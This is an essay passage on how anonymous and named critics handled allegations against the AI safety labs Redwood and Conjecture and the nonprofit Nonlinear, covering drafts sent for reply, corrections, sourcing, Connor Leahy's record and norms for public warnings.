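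The moderators can see a post's IP address and who voted on it. They say they use this information only to catch abuses such as fake accounts and ban evasion, or to address severe safety concerns. They promise never to share IP addresses, but reserve the right to explain a ban publicly even if doing so threatens someone's anonymity. In a dispute about another organization, Nonlinear, they banned eight accounts that one person had used to vote on posts and comments. Such checks can stop one person from posing as many people, but the guide does not require moderators to check whether an accusation is true.

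## What is owed to the people and organizations criticized

Moderators don't check accusations before they appear, so the organization a post criticizes is often the first reader able to spot a mistake. Omega gave Redwood and Conjecture that chance by sending each a draft.

### Drafts, corrections and names

Redwood sent feedback and corrections. Where the two still disagreed, Omega sometimes said so in the post, noting for example that Redwood rejected its claim that the leadership did not see work culture or diversity as a priority. Before publishing the Conjecture critique, Omega advertised for volunteers to check facts and help keep the tone "neutral & fair", and asked a small group of experienced researchers to comment on the draft. It printed Conjecture's full reply at the end of the post, with a list of the changes Omega had made and the points it rejected.

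Both critiques have public logs of later edits. The Conjecture log uses symbols to mark significant changes and changes to Omega's opinions, so someone who read an early version can check whether the advice is still the same. The Redwood log records the removal of the misplaced complaint about flirting.

Before publishing the Redwood post, Omega also deleted the names of a few experienced machine learning researchers whom Redwood had let go. These people had not chosen to take part in the dispute, and a public list of dismissals could have hurt them. But deleting the names made Omega's claim about the dismissals harder to check. When a commenter asked whether Redwood had fired the researchers or they had quit, Omega could only repeat that Redwood had let them go, and the commenter was still confused.

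### How Redwood and Conjecture replied

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied in the comments. He admitted to weak management and wrote that Redwood's most important error had been growing too quickly, which had strained inexperienced managers and contributed to some employees' bad experiences. Two people at Open Philanthropy had warned him several times about growing too fast. He had worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong.

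Thomas also disputed Omega's suggestion that Redwood could have saved time on its failed injury project by reading earlier research more closely. He replied that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts at the start, and that its mistakes did not come from ignorance of the field. Steinhardt, who had advised on the later stages, thought the problem was worth attempting but that Redwood had been too slow to abandon its approach. He wrote that some of the delay did come from unfamiliarity with the literature, including a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem, a detail neither Omega nor Thomas had mentioned.

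Thomas had seen the draft in advance, and one commenter was surprised that his response did not address the shortage of senior researchers, the lack of contact with academics or the conflicts of interest with funders.

Conjecture called the draft about it a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It complained of inaccuracies, criticism of strategies it had already dropped, and references to private conversations that were too vague to rebut. It offered a detailed response only if Omega rewrote the post, preferably as questions and answers. It also offered to debate anyone and to help create a questionnaire for all AI organizations about their safety plans. It agreed its research output had been weak, but suspected some of the accusations came from a disagreement over strategy, because it had criticized effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic.

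Omega said that many people in the movement shared those criticisms and that they had played no part in its assessment. It refused to rewrite the post and said it had no time for a debate, but it made the section on Leahy more neutral.

Conjecture had a good reason not to answer the confidential allegations. A company can't rebut a story about a meeting if it doesn't know which meeting, and Omega acknowledged this difficulty. But much of the critique concerned published research, Leahy's public record and the company's ownership, which Conjecture could have addressed without knowing who Omega's sources were.

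Omega would have handled some of its other criticisms better by asking questions. It wrote that Conjecture might have no solid plan for balancing profit and safety, and invited Conjecture to share one if it had one. Omega could have asked about this before writing the section. A commenter similarly said that Omega should have concentrated on profit, rapid growth and the secrecy policy, and discussed them with Conjecture. Questions would have helped less with the quality of the research, which Omega could judge from what Conjecture had published.

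### Connor Leahy's record

Omega said it would not scrutinize an individual as it did large organizations, but its post on Conjecture included a section on the chief executive's character and trustworthiness. One of its examples was his attempt to copy GPT-2 in 2019, when he was a student.

Omega compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step, so lower is better. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* gives these results on a standard test called WikiText2:

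| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Leahy's replica | 43.79 |
| Best earlier result before GPT-2 | 39.14 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 29.41 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 18.34 |

Leahy's replica was the same size as the largest GPT-2. He later explained publicly that his measurement code was flawed, that he had let test data mix with training data, and that his sample texts came from a half-trained version of the model. He wrote, "I got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on."

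Omega called the project a substantial achievement for a student and gave Leahy credit for admitting the errors. But it also thought the episode showed a lack of rigour, and said it had seen no sign that his behaviour had changed dramatically. Conjecture objected that Omega was using mistakes Leahy had already admitted as evidence of low integrity. Omega then made Leahy's admission more prominent.

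The figures are weak evidence of how careful or honest Leahy was four years later, when he was running a company. Omega's more recent evidence about his honesty came mainly from people it would not name, so readers could check only the old example.

Omega also criticized Leahy for changing his position on releasing language models. In 2019 he planned to publish his full replica, but others persuaded him to delay it. By 2021 he was arguing for open release at EleutherAI, the open-source research group he helped found. In 2022 he announced Conjecture's strict secrecy policy.

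One commenter called this "a pretty poor criticism". The commenter wrote that changing your mind in response to evidence is good, and that treating it as a sign of bad character discourages people from doing so publicly. Omega answered that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or public explanation. It suggested that he might express himself more strongly than he believed, or that his opinions might follow his incentives, since openness had brought rewards at EleutherAI and secrecy suited the more cautious people he worked with later. The commenter found this cynical and unfair. Another reader said that changing your mind is good but hiding your uncertainty is bad, and had no idea which Leahy had done.

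Omega had praised Leahy for delaying the 2019 release, citing it as evidence that he was willing to listen to arguments. To count other changes of mind against him, it needed to explain the difference. Its argument about Conjecture's secrecy policy was better. Conjecture often cited the policy as a reason to trust the company, but Omega believed that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it at any time. If so, outsiders should not rely on the policy, whatever they think of Leahy.

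### Buck Shlegeris's credentials

Omega had called the research background of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, limited. Omega wrote in the Redwood post that he had three years of software engineering experience and two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was very different from modern machine learning. A commenter thought his public profile showed more than ten years in the field. Omega replied that it had counted only substantial software engineering work.

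Steinhardt defended Shlegeris's ability, judging him a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than they were at running experiments but very strong on concepts, and would do best alongside a good experimental researcher or with more practice. Steinhardt was an adviser to Redwood, so he was not neutral, but he had worked with the organization and gave his opinion under his own name.

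Omega acknowledged only in the comments that Steinhardt had changed some contributors' minds. It left the description in the post unchanged, and the edit log does not mention the change of opinion. The description may have been literally accurate, since someone can be a good researcher without much formal experience. But Omega used it to support a criticism of Redwood's expertise, so Omega should have noted the change of opinion beside it.

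### Telling people not to take a job

Two commenters, Marius and Rohin, disagreed about Omega's advice to job-seekers. Marius wanted very strong evidence for a public warning. Marius thought readers would give a lot of weight to a post by an experienced researcher, and that someone looking for a first job might simply not apply. In private, Marius had always fitted such advice to the person's circumstances, but a public warning reaches many more people, who know much less about the subject.

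Rohin saw two reasons to be more lenient towards recommendations than towards warnings. Recommendations help new organizations get started, and they leave people more motivated. But he gave more weight to the fact that organizations promote themselves and correct only the mistakes that hurt them.

Rohin observed that, in practice, people need almost no evidence to recommend an employer. Nobody would call it irresponsible to write that Conjecture was a great place doing great work. He would have liked a higher standard for praise, but if he could change only the standard for warnings, he would lower it to almost nothing. He thought Omega's post was well above that standard.

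Marius ended up accepting the same standard for warnings and recommendations, and called this "a substantial change in position". Marius still wanted both to include any caveats that matter to their readers.

Rohin's argument depends on organizations correcting mistakes, so it is strongest when they can do so. Conjecture could correct an error about its staff numbers, but not an anonymous account of what it had told an official. A warning that relies on such accounts therefore needs stronger evidence than one based on published research.

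When Omega softened its advice, it also said that people might do well at Conjecture if they were excited by its research plan, could work with little mentorship, and were confident they could resist pressure to make AI more powerful. A commenter had asked what someone should do if the only alternative was independent research, and Omega replied in the revised post that it was ambivalent between the two. The revised advice was more useful to a job-seeker than the original warning, and Omega needed no new evidence to write it.

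### Critiques or evaluations

TheAthenians, one of the commenters who wanted evaluations instead of critiques, wrote that looking only for faults would do unjustified damage to organizations with important work to do, and that it also made effective altruism feel hostile.

Omega answered that it did mean to consider organizations' strengths and that the word "critique" may have given the wrong impression. Otherwise, it repeated that organizations already advertised their successes and that one as large as Conjecture could cope with a few volunteers.

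Another commenter, Pablo, preferred that the balance of praise and criticism in Omega's posts match what Omega really thought, rather than lean negative to offset other people's praise. Omega said that it was not aiming for any particular balance and that its next subjects would get more mixed reviews, but it never published those reviews.

Pablo's approach is more useful to someone who reads only one post about an organization. A post that collects faults can still help readers who know how the material was chosen, and Omega could have explained its selection at the start. Omega's defence based on size also works better for Conjecture than for Leahy. Conjecture's staff could help him write a reply, but the judgement of his character would follow him to any later job.

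The exchange was hard on the critics too. Omega's non-technical author wrote on Omega's page of short notes that the days after the Conjecture post had been "pretty tough". The negative comments had upset the author, especially those that seemed to accuse Omega of trying to mislead people, and the author wondered whether readers would have phrased them differently if the post had been signed. The author added, "Sometimes it feels like people don't realize that we are people too". JWS, who had criticized the post, apologized for any unfair part they had played. Readers can reasonably be sceptical of an anonymous critic, but they had no more evidence about Omega's motives than Omega's vaguer claims had offered about Conjecture's.

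### A week to reply

In the same week as the Redwood critique, Kaufman (2023) made a general case in *Run Posts By Orgs* for sending drafts to the organizations being criticized. An organization that gets no warning must either answer in a hurry, perhaps over a weekend, or reply after many readers have lowered their opinion of it and moved on. He suggested giving organizations about a week, and said the writer need not accept any requested changes or further delays.

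Kaufman admitted that his rule would keep a few good posts from ever appearing, because some people, including him, write best when they can publish right away. He thought this was worth it because organizations would give better answers. After readers commented, he added exceptions for writers who feared retaliation, or who had been treated badly by the organization and wanted no more contact with it.

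Sarah Levin, a commenter, argued that critics should not have to assume an organization responds well to criticism until it has shown that it does. Levin would send a draft to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had rewarded its critics with cash prizes, but not to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Levin alleged had once broken a request for confidentiality to prepare a hostile response. Newcomers would not know these histories. Another commenter, Joel McGuire, thought critics should take more care when their target is weaker than they are, or when the charge is more serious.

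Omega's experience supports Kaufman's advice in cases where the critic can stay hidden. Conjecture responded with hostility, but Omega still published, corrected some of its wording and let readers see the company's objections immediately. The draft also gave Conjecture time to work out how Omega might have obtained its confidential material. That could be a good reason not to send a draft if the critic's story would identify them.

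### A named investigator with unnamed sources

A dispute later that year involved a different arrangement. Nonlinear is a small effective altruist organization that Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded in 2021. According to *Practically a Book Review*, it ran many small projects, including prizes and a podcast of forum posts. In September, Ben Pace (2023) published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which reported allegations by two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They alleged very low pay, isolation, and pressure to do things they later regretted, and both feared retaliation for speaking to him.

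Pace had managed a shared office that Woods had asked to visit. He had heard vague anonymous warnings about Nonlinear but let her come, because people could easily abuse a system that banned visitors on such evidence. Further complaints led him to spend between 100 and 200 hours investigating. He interviewed 10 to 15 people and spoke to Nonlinear's founders for three hours.

Because Pace used his own name, readers knew who had chosen the evidence and could question him about it. He also explained why he believed his sources. People he trusted had vouched for Chloe. Nonlinear's staff and a few others had questioned Alice's honesty, but she had readily shown him messages and bank records. Omega gave readers no comparable account of how it had tested its sources. Pace also warned that he had searched for negative information. He advised readers to imagine the worst credible material such a search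 would find about a typical organization, and to change their opinion only to the extent that his findings were worse or better.

Joel Becker, whom Pace had interviewed, pointed out that Pace's selection could have affected the result in both directions, since Pace also had reason to leave out complaints with weaker evidence. Becker also understood that Alice and Chloe wanted to protect one member of Nonlinear's team from any consequences. He asked Pace to remove that person's name, but it stayed in the post.

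Nonlinear said it disputed at least 85 of Pace's claims. Spartz asked him to say so at the top of the post, because readers were mistaking Pace's summary of Nonlinear's position for its full response. Pace added a notice within days. Nonlinear published its full reply in December, three months after the accusations. *Nonlinear's Evidence* called Pace well-intentioned but said he had relied mostly on two employees out of 21, and alleged that one of them had a history of accusing employers and others of abuse. Pace had counted about seven employees and interns in all, so the two sides disagreed about how many people had worked there even though both were named.

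Nonlinear asked Pace for more time to gather its evidence before he published, and he refused. In December the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains criticized this decision in *Effective Aspersions*, a long post about the investigation. TracingWoodgrains had not shared that whole post in advance either, though someone involved in the investigation got advance notice and a chance to check the section with new information. TracingWoodgrains explained that most of the rest came from their public conversations.

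Pace's choice is easier to defend under Kaufman's exception for retaliation than under his general rule. Pace thought his sources' fears were justified and believed that Nonlinear had tried to stop the information from spreading. But he had already discussed the allegations with the founders, so they knew roughly what was coming. The events were also more than a year old, so another week seems a small delay, though it could feel long to a frightened source. He could have set a deadline and promised to publish that day regardless of what Nonlinear sent. This would have let him correct checkable errors, such as a wrong payment or date, before thousands of people read them.

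Publication made it easier for one source, Chloe, to speak. She had found it painful and frightening to discuss her experience beforehand, but afterwards she wrote a long account under the same pseudonym. Pace announced on 15 September that he did not intend to do any more work on the investigation. When Nonlinear replied in December, he added a link to the reply, but readers could no longer count on him to investigate its counterclaims.
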